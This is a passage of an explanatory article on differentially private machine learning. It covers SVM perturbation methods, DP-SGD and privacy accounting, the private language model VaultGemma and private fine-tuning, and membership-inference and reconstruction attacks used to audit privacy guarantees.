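
An ordinary linear SVM on these features then approximates the kernel SVM. The provider adds noise to its 2*m* weights and publishes them with the random vectors. Those vectors reveal nothing about anyone, because they come from the kernel and not from the data. Every feature list has length exactly 1, so the noise scale follows from the earlier formula with *F* = 2*m*:

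λ = 4C√(2m)/(εn)

Rubinstein and colleagues print this result twice, once with εn mistakenly placed under the square root. The derivation supports the version given here.

Accuracy now depends on two errors, one from the noise and one from the approximate kernel. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that an SVM changes little when its kernel changes little, but the kernel error has to be of order (α/C)². Since that error falls only as 1/√m, *m* has to be of order (C/α)⁴. For inputs with ten coordinates, *C* = 1 and α = 0.1, the theorem requires tens of billions of random vectors. In large-scale learning, good approximations often need far fewer vectors than there are training records, so the requirement is probably very pessimistic. Chaudhuri and colleagues use the same technique but are wary of it, because the approximation needs many features and private methods get worse as the number of features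 grows.

### Too accurate to be private

A better mechanism might need less noise, but for simple counts, a limit on how much less was known before differential privacy was defined. Rubinstein and colleagues recount a 2003 result by Dinur and Nissim about a server that holds one secret bit for each of *n* people. The server answers questions of the form "how many people in this group have a 1?" with some error. If the error grows more slowly than √n, an attacker can reconstruct all but a vanishing share of the bits.

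The attack is simplest to explain if the attacker can ask for the total of every possible group. Suppose each answer is off by at most *E*, and the attacker picks any list of bits that agrees with all the answers to within *E*. Take the group of people to whom the list wrongly assigns a 1. Its true total is zero, and its total in the list is the number of people in the group. Both totals are within *E* of the server's answer, so the group has at most 2*E* people. By the same argument, the list wrongly assigns a 0 to at most 2*E* people, so it has at most 4*E* errors. With 1,000 people and answers off by at most 10, the attacker gets at least 960 bits right. Asking about every possible group drawn from 1,000 people is impossible in practice, and the √n threshold applies when the attacker can ask only a feasible number of questions.

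For the SVM, Rubinstein and colleagues define the optimal differential privacy as the smallest ε that any mechanism can guarantee while staying useful at a given α and η. Any such mechanism gives an upper bound on it. They use their own mechanism for kernels to derive a bound that scales as 1/(α³n), leaving out logarithms and holding *C* fixed. The derivation is flawed because it allows noise of about α/ln √m, whereas their accuracy proof allows only about α/√m. With the smaller noise level, the bound scales as 1/(α⁵n). Both bounds fall in proportion to 1/n when α is fixed, but halving α multiplies the first by about 8 and the second by about 32.

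The lower bound applies to every mechanism, including ones nobody has invented. If α is below √C/(2n), then a useful mechanism for the linear SVM must have

ε ≥ ln((1 − η)/η)

The proof needs only two datasets, in which every input is a single number:

1. Choose a small positive number *s*. Of the first *n* − 1 records, place half at −2*s* with label −1 and half at 2*s* with label +1. Place the last record at *s*, with label −1 in the first dataset and +1 in the second.
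2. If *s* is below 1/(2√C), every score falls short of 1, so every record incurs some loss and the best weight is simply (C/n) × Σ yᵢxᵢ. Changing the last label moves this weight by 2Cs/n.
3. Choose *s* just above nα/C, which is possible when α is below √C/(2n). The two weights then differ by more than 2α, and so do the two scores at *x* = 1.
4. On the first dataset, a useful mechanism gives a score within α of the first SVM's with probability at least 1 − η. On the second dataset it must land near the second SVM's score instead, so it lands near the first with probability at most η.
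5. The probability of this one event differs between neighbouring datasets by a factor of at least (1 − η)/η. Differential privacy allows at most e^ε.

A mechanism that succeeds 95% of the time therefore needs an ε of at least 2.9, and one that succeeds 99% of the time needs at least 4.6. Equivalently, the failure probability must be at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1. Rubinstein and colleagues also restate the result as η ≥ e^−ε, which would be 37% at ε = 1, but their proof does not establish this stronger bound.

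This limit rarely matters in practice. With 10,000 records and *C* = 1, it applies only to mechanisms whose scores stay within 0.00005 of the ordinary ones. On data with a single feature of size at most 1, the Laplace version at ε = 1 guarantees scores within about 0.003 with 95% probability, which is about sixty times looser. Neither result covers errors between these two values, and Rubinstein and colleagues list bounds for larger α as an open problem. Biggio and colleagues, who include Rubinstein, describe the datasets behind the lower bounds as pathological and unrealistic.

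The Gaussian kernel gives a stronger limit. Put *n* − 1 negative records at the origin and one positive record somewhere on a circle around it. A narrow kernel raises the score only close to the positive record, so every well-separated position on the circle gives a noticeably different SVM. With *N* such positions, a failed attempt has *N* − 1 wrong places to land, and at least one of them must be very unlikely. For α below C/(4n) and *n* above *C*, the requirement becomes

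ε ≥ ln((1 − η)(N − 1)/η)

where *N* is about 3.4/σ. At 95% reliability that means an ε of at least 6.4 for σ = 0.1 and 8.8 for σ = 0.01. No finite ε suffices for every kernel width at once.

### Noise in the objective instead of the weights

Chaudhuri and colleagues call this approach output perturbation because it trains normally and then adds noise to the output. Their version uses the tighter sensitivity bound and noise that is equally likely to point in any direction. In the example with 100 features and *C* = 1, this version moves the weights an average distance of 0.02, compared with about 0.057 for independent Laplace noise.

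They also proposed a different method, objective perturbation, which puts the noise into the training problem. It minimises

(1/n) × Σ loss + (Λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) b·w

Here Λ equals 1/C, and *b* is a random vector whose average length is about 2F/ε. The last term tilts the objective slightly in a random direction. Training finds the exact minimum of the tilted objective, and the provider publishes it without adding more noise.

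To see why this protects a record, suppose an attacker knows the data and sees the published weights. Because the gradient is zero at the minimum, the attacker can solve for the only *b* that fits. Replacing one record changes that *b* by a distance of at most 2 when *B* = 1. The density of *b* falls off exponentially with length, at a rate chosen so that a shift of 2 changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε′, where ε′ is slightly below ε.

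The difference between ε and ε′ accounts for a second effect. Replacing a record also changes how densely the possible values of *b* map onto weights. This density changes by a factor of at most (1 + c/(nΛ))², where *c* bounds how sharply the loss can curve. For logistic regression, a related classifier with a smooth loss, *c* is 1/4. On Adult with Λ = 0.003, the correction uses less than 0.004 of an ε of 0.1. If Λ is so small that the correction would use up all of ε, the algorithm adds extra regularisation, which pulls the weights more strongly towards small values.

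The hinge loss has a corner, where its curvature is infinite, so objective perturbation cannot use it directly. Chaudhuri and colleagues replace it with the Huber loss, which rounds off the corner. Rubinstein and colleagues' version of output perturbation works with the unmodified hinge loss.

Objective perturbation is more accurate because tilting the objective moves the minimum least in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Output perturbation adds noise to the finished weights equally in every direction, including directions in which a small change spoils many predictions. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove how many records are sufficient for each method to come within *g* of the loss of a good reference classifier. For output perturbation, one term in that number grows as *F*/(g^1.5 ε) and with the square of the reference weights' length. For objective perturbation, the terms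 that involve *F* grow only as *F*/(gε) and in proportion to that length. Long weight vectors go with narrow gaps between the classes, so the advantage of objective perturbation should be largest on hard problems.

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested both methods on Adult and on 70,000 records from KDDCup99, a dataset of network connections where the task is to detect denial-of-service attacks. The table gives error rates at ε = 0.1, each for the best of eight values of Λ.

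| Data and classifier | No privacy | Noise in the objective | Noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 15.3% | 21.6% | 24.0% |
| Adult, Huber SVM | 15.2% | 20.5% | 23.8% |
| KDDCup99, logistic regression | 0.16% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| KDDCup99, Huber SVM | 0.13% | 0.64% | 0.92% |

On the Adult dataset, adding noise to the weights leaves a classifier barely better than always answering "no". Adding noise to the objective instead recovers some of the lost accuracy, but privacy still adds more than five percentage points of error. On KDDCup99, which is much easier, always answering "no" is wrong about 19% of the time, while both private SVMs have error rates below 1%.

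These figures make the private methods look somewhat better than they are, because choosing the best Λ by comparing errors also uses the data, and the privacy guarantee doesn't account for that use. The choice of Λ greatly affects accuracy. Non-private training on Adult did best at Λ = 10⁻⁷, where adding noise to the weights gave an error of 53%, worse than random guessing. The private methods needed a Λ tens of thousands of times larger.

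Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore offer a private way to choose Λ. The provider splits the data into equal parts, trains a private classifier for each candidate Λ on a separate part, and counts each classifier's mistakes *z* on the remaining part. It then picks a classifier at random, with probability proportional to e^(−εz/2). Each record is in only one part, so the whole procedure remains ε-differentially private. With five candidates and ε = 0.1, there is a 95% probability that the chosen classifier makes at most 92 more test mistakes than the best one, which is negligible among 25,000 test records. But each classifier is trained on only a fraction of the data, and the Adult dataset turned out to be too small for the method.

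Later work has narrowed the gap between the two approaches. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization with Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2019) proves that adding noise to the objective is equivalent to adding noise to the output of the dual problem, which restates the same training task in other variables. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) improves output perturbation by changing the shape of the noise. The new noise outperformed the usual Gaussian noise at every privacy level tested on logistic regression. On one text dataset at ε = 0.1, the private classifier reached 95.6% accuracy, against 93.8% for the non-private baseline. Noise contains no information about the data, so the baseline was probably poorly tuned.

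The privacy proof for objective perturbation assumes that training reaches the exact minimum, but real software stops when it is close enough. *Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (2026) allows for approximate solutions. It adds a random quadratic term to the objective instead of a random linear one, and it no longer needs a bound on the loss's gradient, though its guarantee has a nonzero δ.

Both of Chaudhuri and colleagues' proofs also require strong convexity, meaning the objective curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The LASSO method breaks this condition because it penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, instead of their squares, to set most weights to zero. One record can then change the solution a lot. *Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms* (2026) studies that case with an average measure of leakage, which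 is weaker than differential privacy. Adding noise to the objective could leak less information than adding it to the output when the same weights stayed nonzero after a record changed. In some settings, though, adding more noise to the objective did not steadily improve privacy, because the noise also affected which weights were zero.

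## Private training of neural networks and language models

The privacy proof for the support vector machine uses convexity to limit how far one record can move the best weights. A neural network passes its input through several layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function between them, and its training loss is not convex and has many local minima. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) notes that many earlier private methods don't apply to deep networks because their proofs assume convexity or smoothness.

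The problem arises even with a single weight *w*. Suppose record *i* contributes a loss of (w² − 1)² − yᵢw, where yᵢ is +1 or −1. If the labels of all the other records cancel out, the last record determines whether the average loss is lowest near *w* = 1 or near *w* = −1. Replacing that record with one of the opposite label moves the best weight by about 2, however many records there are. Noise large enough to hide that change would also obscure the weight itself, whose size is about 1.

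In practice, neural network training takes many small steps that reduce the loss from a random start, without seeking its minimum. There is usually no useful bound on how far one record can shift the final parameters. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that noise sized for the worst case would destroy the model's usefulness. They instead limited one record's effect on each training step and added up the privacy loss over all the steps. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, is still the usual way to train a neural network privately.

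### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. At each step, SGD averages the gradients of a small random batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

DP-SGD adds a clipping threshold *R* and a noise multiplier σ. With *N* training examples and a sampling rate *q*, each step runs as follows:

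1. Draw a batch by including each example independently with probability *q*.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients by scaling down any that is longer than *R* until its length is exactly *R*.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*R* to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size, *qN*.
5. Multiply the result by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

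Clipping limits the influence of any one example, as convexity did for the support vector machine. Adding or removing one example changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most *R*, for any network and any loss, even if an attacker wrote the example. This section defines neighbouring datasets by addition and removal; replacing an example could change the sum by 2*R*. Each example's gradient must be clipped separately because if only the batch average were clipped, one extreme example could still determine its direction.

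Adding noise in proportion to *R* then makes the step differentially private. Dividing by the expected batch size, which is fixed, avoids leaking how many examples the batch contained. The update uses only the noisy gradient and the earlier weights, so it causes no further privacy loss. Composition still applies when the next step computes its gradients at the new weights. Since the proof assumes every noisy gradient is published, the guarantee holds even against an attacker who sees the weights after each step.

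Suppose a model has two weights, currently (2, 1), and 400 training examples. Let *q* be 1%, so the expected batch size is 4, and let *R* = 1, σ = 1 and the learning rate be 0.1. Suppose the draw picks three examples, with gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0) and (0, −0.8). The first has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), and the other two stay as they are. The clipped gradients sum to (1.2, 0). If the noise is (−0.3, 0.5), the noisy sum is (0.9, 0.5), and dividing by 4 gives (0.225, 0.125). The new weights are (2, 1) − 0.1 × (0.225, 0.125) = (1.9775, 0.9875).

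Without the example whose gradient was (3, 4), the clipped sum would have been (0.6, −0.8), which is 1 away from (1.2, 0). The difference would still be 1 if that gradient had been (300, 400).

The unclipped gradients in this example sum to (3.6, 3.2) and would have moved both weights. After clipping, only noise moves the second weight. A higher clipping threshold distorts the gradients less but requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to the median length of the unclipped gradients. With only three examples, the noise is almost as large as the signal. A batch a thousand times larger would have the same noise in its sum but far more signal, so private training works better with large batches.

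### Adding up ten thousand steps

Abadi and colleagues calculated the privacy loss for a setting that fits MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The expected batch size is 600, so *q* is 1%. The noise multiplier is 4, the total δ is 10⁻⁵, and training runs for 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data.

Simple composition gives a bound too weak to be useful here. If each of the 10,000 steps used the whole dataset and got an equal share of δ (10⁻⁹), each would have an ε of about 1.4, for a total of about 14,000.

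Random sampling helps a great deal, because most steps never touch Alice's record. Let *D* contain her record and *D′* lack it. With probability 1 − *q*, the batch leaves her out and the output has the same distribution as on *D′*. With probability *q*, the batch includes her, and any outcome is at most e^ε times as likely as on *D′*. The overall ratio is therefore at most (1 − q) + q × e^ε, and the step's privacy parameter becomes

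ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, prove that this formula is the best possible in general, and that δ shrinks to *q*δ. At *q* = 1%, sampling reduces an ε of 1 to 0.017, but an ε of 8 only to 3.4. The reduction depends on keeping the batches secret and drawing them the way the proof assumes. Abadi and colleagues' own software instead shuffled the data and divided it into batches, and this kind of mismatch matters when researchers audit such guarantees.

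In the MNIST setting, sampling reduces the ε of each step to about 0.022, and the steps add up to about 220. The square-root composition formula lowers the total to about 17, and Abadi and colleagues report 9.34 for their version of this calculation. Their moments accountant gives 1.26.

The moments accountant gains so much by following the privacy loss itself instead of its worst case. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities on *D* and on *D′*. It varies with the noise, and over a series of steps the losses add up, partly cancelling. For a range of positive numbers λ, the accountant computes the average of e^(λ × loss) at each step. The logarithms of these averages also add up over the steps. If their total is *A*, Markov's inequality limits the probability that the overall loss exceeds ε to e^(A − λε). Setting this equal to δ gives

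ε = (A + ln(1/δ)) / λ

and the accountant picks the λ that makes ε smallest.

In *Rényi Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2017) turned the same idea into a definition of privacy that limits the Rényi divergence between the two output distributions. At order α = λ + 1, this divergence equals *A*/λ. *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection* (2025) gives the formula for Gaussian noise. In DP-SGD's notation, it limits the divergence for a step without sampling to α/(2σ²).

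This makes it possible to check the 1.26 by hand. With σ = 4, a step on the full dataset gives a divergence of α/32. Sampling multiplies this by about *q*², or 1/10,000, because it shrinks the difference between the two distributions by a factor of *q*, and for small differences the divergence grows as the square of the difference. The 10,000 steps bring the total back to α/32. Converting to ordinary differential privacy adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). At α = 20, the result is 0.625 + 0.606, or about 1.23. The *q*² rule is an approximation that fails when α is large or σ is small. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) analyses the combination of sampling and noise in detail.

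In well-behaved settings like this one, ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T/σ, where *T* is the number of steps. Training for 400 passes instead of 100 raises Abadi and colleagues' ε from 1.26 to 2.55.

Converting from Rényi divergence back to ε and δ loses some information, because Markov's inequality is loose. Numerical accountants avoid the conversion by computing the whole distribution of the privacy loss. The total loss is a sum of independent terms, so its distribution is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform computes quickly. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela, 2019) applied this method to DP-SGD. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) made it much faster, with upper and lower bounds on ε that nearly coincide. Gopi et al. estimate that if better accounting shows a run's ε is 1 rather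 than 2, the developer can train for four times as many passes while keeping ε within 2.

A shortcut that needs less computation treats the total privacy loss as normally distributed, since it is a sum of many small terms. For the MNIST setting, this gives an ε of about 0.94, which suggests that 1.26 was somewhat pessimistic. But Gopi and colleagues found that the shortcut can seriously understate ε, so it is unsafe as a guarantee.

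Privacy accounting can still be slow for newer variants of the algorithm. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) considers one where each of 600,000 users sends only part of a gradient. It cuts the time to find the right noise level from several hours to at most a few minutes.

### The cost in accuracy for small networks

On MNIST, Abadi and colleagues' non-private network classified 98.3% of test images correctly. The private version reached 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. At ε = 2, it made about three times as many mistakes as the non-private network.

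Privacy reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. The private network reached 73% at ε = 8, 70% at ε = 4 and 67% at ε = 2. The same design reached about 86% when trained without privacy, and the best networks of 2016 reached about 96.5%. The private network also benefited from early layers that Abadi and colleagues took from a model trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset that they treated as public. The non-private version with those layers reached about 80%. Critics dispute whether such public data is free of privacy concerns.

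### Why large models need enormous batches

DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, while each gradient is still clipped to a length of at most *R*. With a billion weights and a noise multiplier of 0.6, the noise has a length of about 19,000*R*, whereas the sum of 1,000 clipped gradients has a length of at most 1,000*R*.

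Training can still work when noise dominates in this sense, because the noise spreads over all directions while the gradients concentrate in a few. But Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) show in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that the noise stops a common way to save money from working, which is to tune the learning rate on a small model and then use a scaling rule to set it for a large one. Under the standard rule, the useful part of each private update shrinks as the model gets wider. The paper's method makes the learning rate transfer again by adjusting noise and clipping so that every layer has the same ratio of noise to signal in both models.

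In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a computing budget when training with differential privacy. They trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters (weights) at 18 levels of noise. They used privacy accounting to predict the loss for other batch sizes, datasets and values of ε.

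McKenna and colleagues found that private models should be much smaller than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The rest of the budget should go into larger batches and more training. A common rule for training without privacy is to use 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For ε between 1 and 10, ratios between 1,000 and 100,000 worked well.

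More computing also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levelled off at about 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters. Lowering it further would require data from more people or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a billion-parameter model well might require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

Loosening the privacy guarantee doesn't quickly restore normal training. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like it does at ε = 1 than like it does without noise.

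### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained privately from the start using these scaling laws. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens.

Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, and used about 3 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate. The dataset holds 13 trillion tokens, so each sequence entered a batch about four times on average.

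VaultGemma needed a numerical accountant because the bell-curve approximation misses rare events that matter at its settings. The approximation would give an ε of about 0.26, far below the reported 2.0. VaultGemma's noise multiplier is low and its sampling rate is tiny, so the largest privacy losses come from rare steps in which a sequence is in the batch and the noise happens not to hide it.

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". This slightly overstates the guarantee, because at ε = 2 an attacker who accepts 1% false positives could still detect up to 7.4% of the training sequences. The guarantee is also much weaker for text that spans several sequences. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and the accounting treats each copy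 as a separate unit, so seven copies of one sequence together have an ε of 14, which is almost no formal protection. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that protecting whole users would be better where the data show who wrote what.

The technical report also describes a test for memorised text. The team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma but found some in every non-private Gemma model.

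The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model from the same year, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
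| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna describe the gap as roughly five years of progress. VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on factual questions but is clearly worse at continuing passages.

Factual accuracy seems to suffer most from private training. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles and measured the share of their claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%. Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4%, and Gemma 2 2B, which is larger than VaultGemma but was trained on the same data mixture, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though all the articles were written after its release and VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

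Privacy requires some of this, since a private model must not depend much on a fact that appears only once. But a fact may have to appear far more often than that before a private model learns it. Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, over 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The invented facts filled only 580 sentences per pass, and noise matters much less in very large datasets, so these results probably overstate the problem for a model like VaultGemma.

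No larger language model trained privately from scratch seems to have come out since VaultGemma. In November 2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* still used VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining.

### Private fine-tuning

Most private training of language models is fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model that someone else trained without privacy and trains it further on a smaller, sensitive dataset. The privacy guarantee covers only the new data. The model has already learned the language, so it has much less to learn from the noisy updates.

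Private training loses little accuracy on simple tasks. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) covers fine-tuning of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B at ε = 2 and ε = 9. When DP-SGD trained only a small set of added weights, the model sorted BBC news articles by topic with 93.1% to 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.5% without privacy. Its summaries of US bills scored 0.487 to 0.49 on a standard measure, compared with 0.491 without privacy.

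Learning new facts is harder. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that included AI topics too recent for it to know. They chose GPT-J because its training data are public, which let them make sure that the articles were new to it. Fine-tuning without privacy raised the share of supported claims on the recent topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model had learned little or nothing about them.

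Private training is also less effective at teaching a model which answers people prefer. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After one pass through the data at ε = 16, the model ranked the preferred answer higher in 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% for non-private training and 50% for guessing. Changing the clipping threshold did not clearly help.

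Private training on that model also took six times as long, mainly because it handles each example's gradient separately. Ordinary software adds the gradients together during computation, which saves time and memory. The randomised clipping method tested on Llama estimates the length of each gradient from random projections instead of computing it exactly, which cut peak memory use by 15% to 40% with similar accuracy.

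Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) describes the private training of models that predict the next word on Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. In 2022, the Spanish model became the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal privacy guarantee, at ε = 8.9 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained it with DP-FTRL, a relative of DP-SGD.

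Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* adds that the extra noise needed to protect everything one person has typed becomes a bigger problem as models grow.

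## Testing the privacy guarantee with attacks and audits

Privacy accounting gives an upper bound on what any attacker could learn about a training record. It doesn't show how much real attackers learn, or whether the software does what the proof assumes. Researchers study both questions by attacking trained models, usually with membership inference.

### From loss thresholds to likelihood ratios

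A model's loss is usually lower on its training examples than on similar new ones, because training reduces it. The simplest attack guesses that a record was a member of the training set whenever the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* on a network trained on half of CIFAR-10, with 92% test accuracy. Given equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right about 60% of the time.

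But the attack could not identify members with any confidence. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, although the attack should have been most reliable there. It recognised non-members well, since none of the 1% of images with the highest loss had been in the training data.

Average accuracy does not show this difference. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Only the first seriously harms anyone, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% or lower.

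The loss threshold fails because some images are easy. A model has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this by using shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, so that half of them include the record in question.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability *p* that it gives the record's correct label and computes ln(p/(1 − p)), which is roughly normally distributed.
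3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that didn't.
4. The attacker computes the same value for the target model and divides the height of the first curve there by the height of the second. A high ratio means "member".

Suppose the two curves for a difficult image are centred on 4 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model is 97% confident of the label, the value is 3.5 and the ratio is about 20. For an easy image with curves centred on 6 and 5.8, a model that is 99.8% confident gives a value of about 6 and a ratio of only 1.02. A loss threshold would flag the easy image as a training member before the difficult one, because the model is more confident of its label.

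The table gives Carlini and colleagues' results with 256 shadow models. They trained a small GPT-2 for 20 passes over WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text.

| Training data | Loss threshold: accuracy | Loss threshold: TPR at 0.1% FPR | LiRA: accuracy | LiRA: TPR at 0.1% FPR | LiRA: TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 0.0% | 82.6% | 27.6% | 11.2% |
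| WikiText-103 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 1.4% | 0.09% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA is only about four points more accurate than the loss threshold, but it reliably identifies members that the loss threshold cannot. These models were trained without differential privacy. If the rates are exact, a TPR 2,200 times the FPR would be impossible at any ε below about 7.7. But with 25,000 non-members and ten repetitions, an FPR of 0.001% amounts to two or three false positives, so the ratio is a rough estimate.

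The 2026 paper *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* says LiRA is still widely regarded as the best attack at very low false-positive rates for someone who sees only a model's outputs. It also reports that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio of test loss to training loss, which a developer can monitor without running an attack. The ratio is only a rough guide. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack at low false-positive rates than their models for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, even though the CIFAR-10 models did better on new images.

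### Attacks on language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute to use on language models because the attacker has to train all the shadow models. Many researchers instead used attacks that needed less compute, and these often did no better than guessing. Some researchers reported an AUC of about 0.8, where AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. But their non-members were texts written after the model's training data ended, so the attack could succeed just by telling newer text from older.

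In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the compute-intensive version of the attack, training over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from the web. When each model made one pass through the usual amount of data for its size, LiRA's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. The most vulnerable model had 85 million parameters, and the billion-parameter model was among the least vulnerable. When every model trained on the same 8.3 million examples, however, the larger models were more vulnerable.

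Training on the same data repeatedly increased the leak. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.62 after one pass through the data, but 0.74 when Hayes and colleagues used half the data twice. It reached 0.80 against a 140-million-parameter model after ten passes. Longer texts and those used late in training also tended to be more exposed.

Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that their attack did not identify even a few people with certainty. An AUC below 0.7 does not rule out such cases, because AUC is an average. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest for the 140-million-parameter model after one pass, 713 were members. Half of all candidates were members, so at that threshold the TPR was only about 2.5 times the FPR, compared with thousands of times on CIFAR-10.

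The 713 texts were also hard to extract. Given the first 50 tokens of the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to produce the next 50. An attacker can therefore detect that a model trained on a text even when the model is unlikely to repeat it.

### Reconstructing the missing record

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) study an attacker who knows every training record but one in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. For logistic regression trained without privacy, the attacker can recover the missing record with algebra. At the minimum of the training objective, the gradients of all the records and of the regularisation term sum to zero. The attacker can calculate every term except the missing record's gradient, find that gradient by subtraction, and solve for the record.

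For a record with features *x* and a label *y* of 0 or 1, the gradient is (*p* − *y*)*x* for the weights and *p* − *y* for the intercept, where *p* is the model's predicted probability of label 1. Dividing the weight gradient by the intercept gradient gives *x*. If subtraction leaves (−0.1, −0.16) for two weights and −0.2 for the intercept, the missing features are 0.5 and 0.8, and the label is 1 because *p* − *y* is negative.

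Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle, Cherubin and Hayes trained a second network that takes the first network's weights as input and outputs the missing record. They showed that ordinary image classifiers can store enough information to reconstruct that record closely.

Differential privacy limits any such attack. Suppose that without seeing the model, the attacker's best guess would be right with probability κ. With the model, the probability is at most

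e^ε × κ + δ

To prove this, take any possible record *z* and let *S* be the set of models that would lead the attacker to guess *z*. The probability that training with *z* produces a model in *S* is at most e^ε times the probability that training without *z* does, plus δ. A model trained without the missing record contains no information about it, so a guess based on that model is correct with probability at most κ. Averaging over the possible records gives the bound.

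If the secret is a nine-digit number and all values are equally likely, κ is one in a billion. At ε = 8 the attacker's chance of success is then at most about three in a million, plus δ. For a four-digit PIN it could be as high as 30%, and for a yes-or-no fact the bound is useless. An ε too large to prevent membership inference can therefore still protect a long secret, if the attacker has no other way to narrow it down. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes also found that differential privacy could stop their attacks at settings that reduced accuracy very little.

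### Turning error rates into a lower bound on ε

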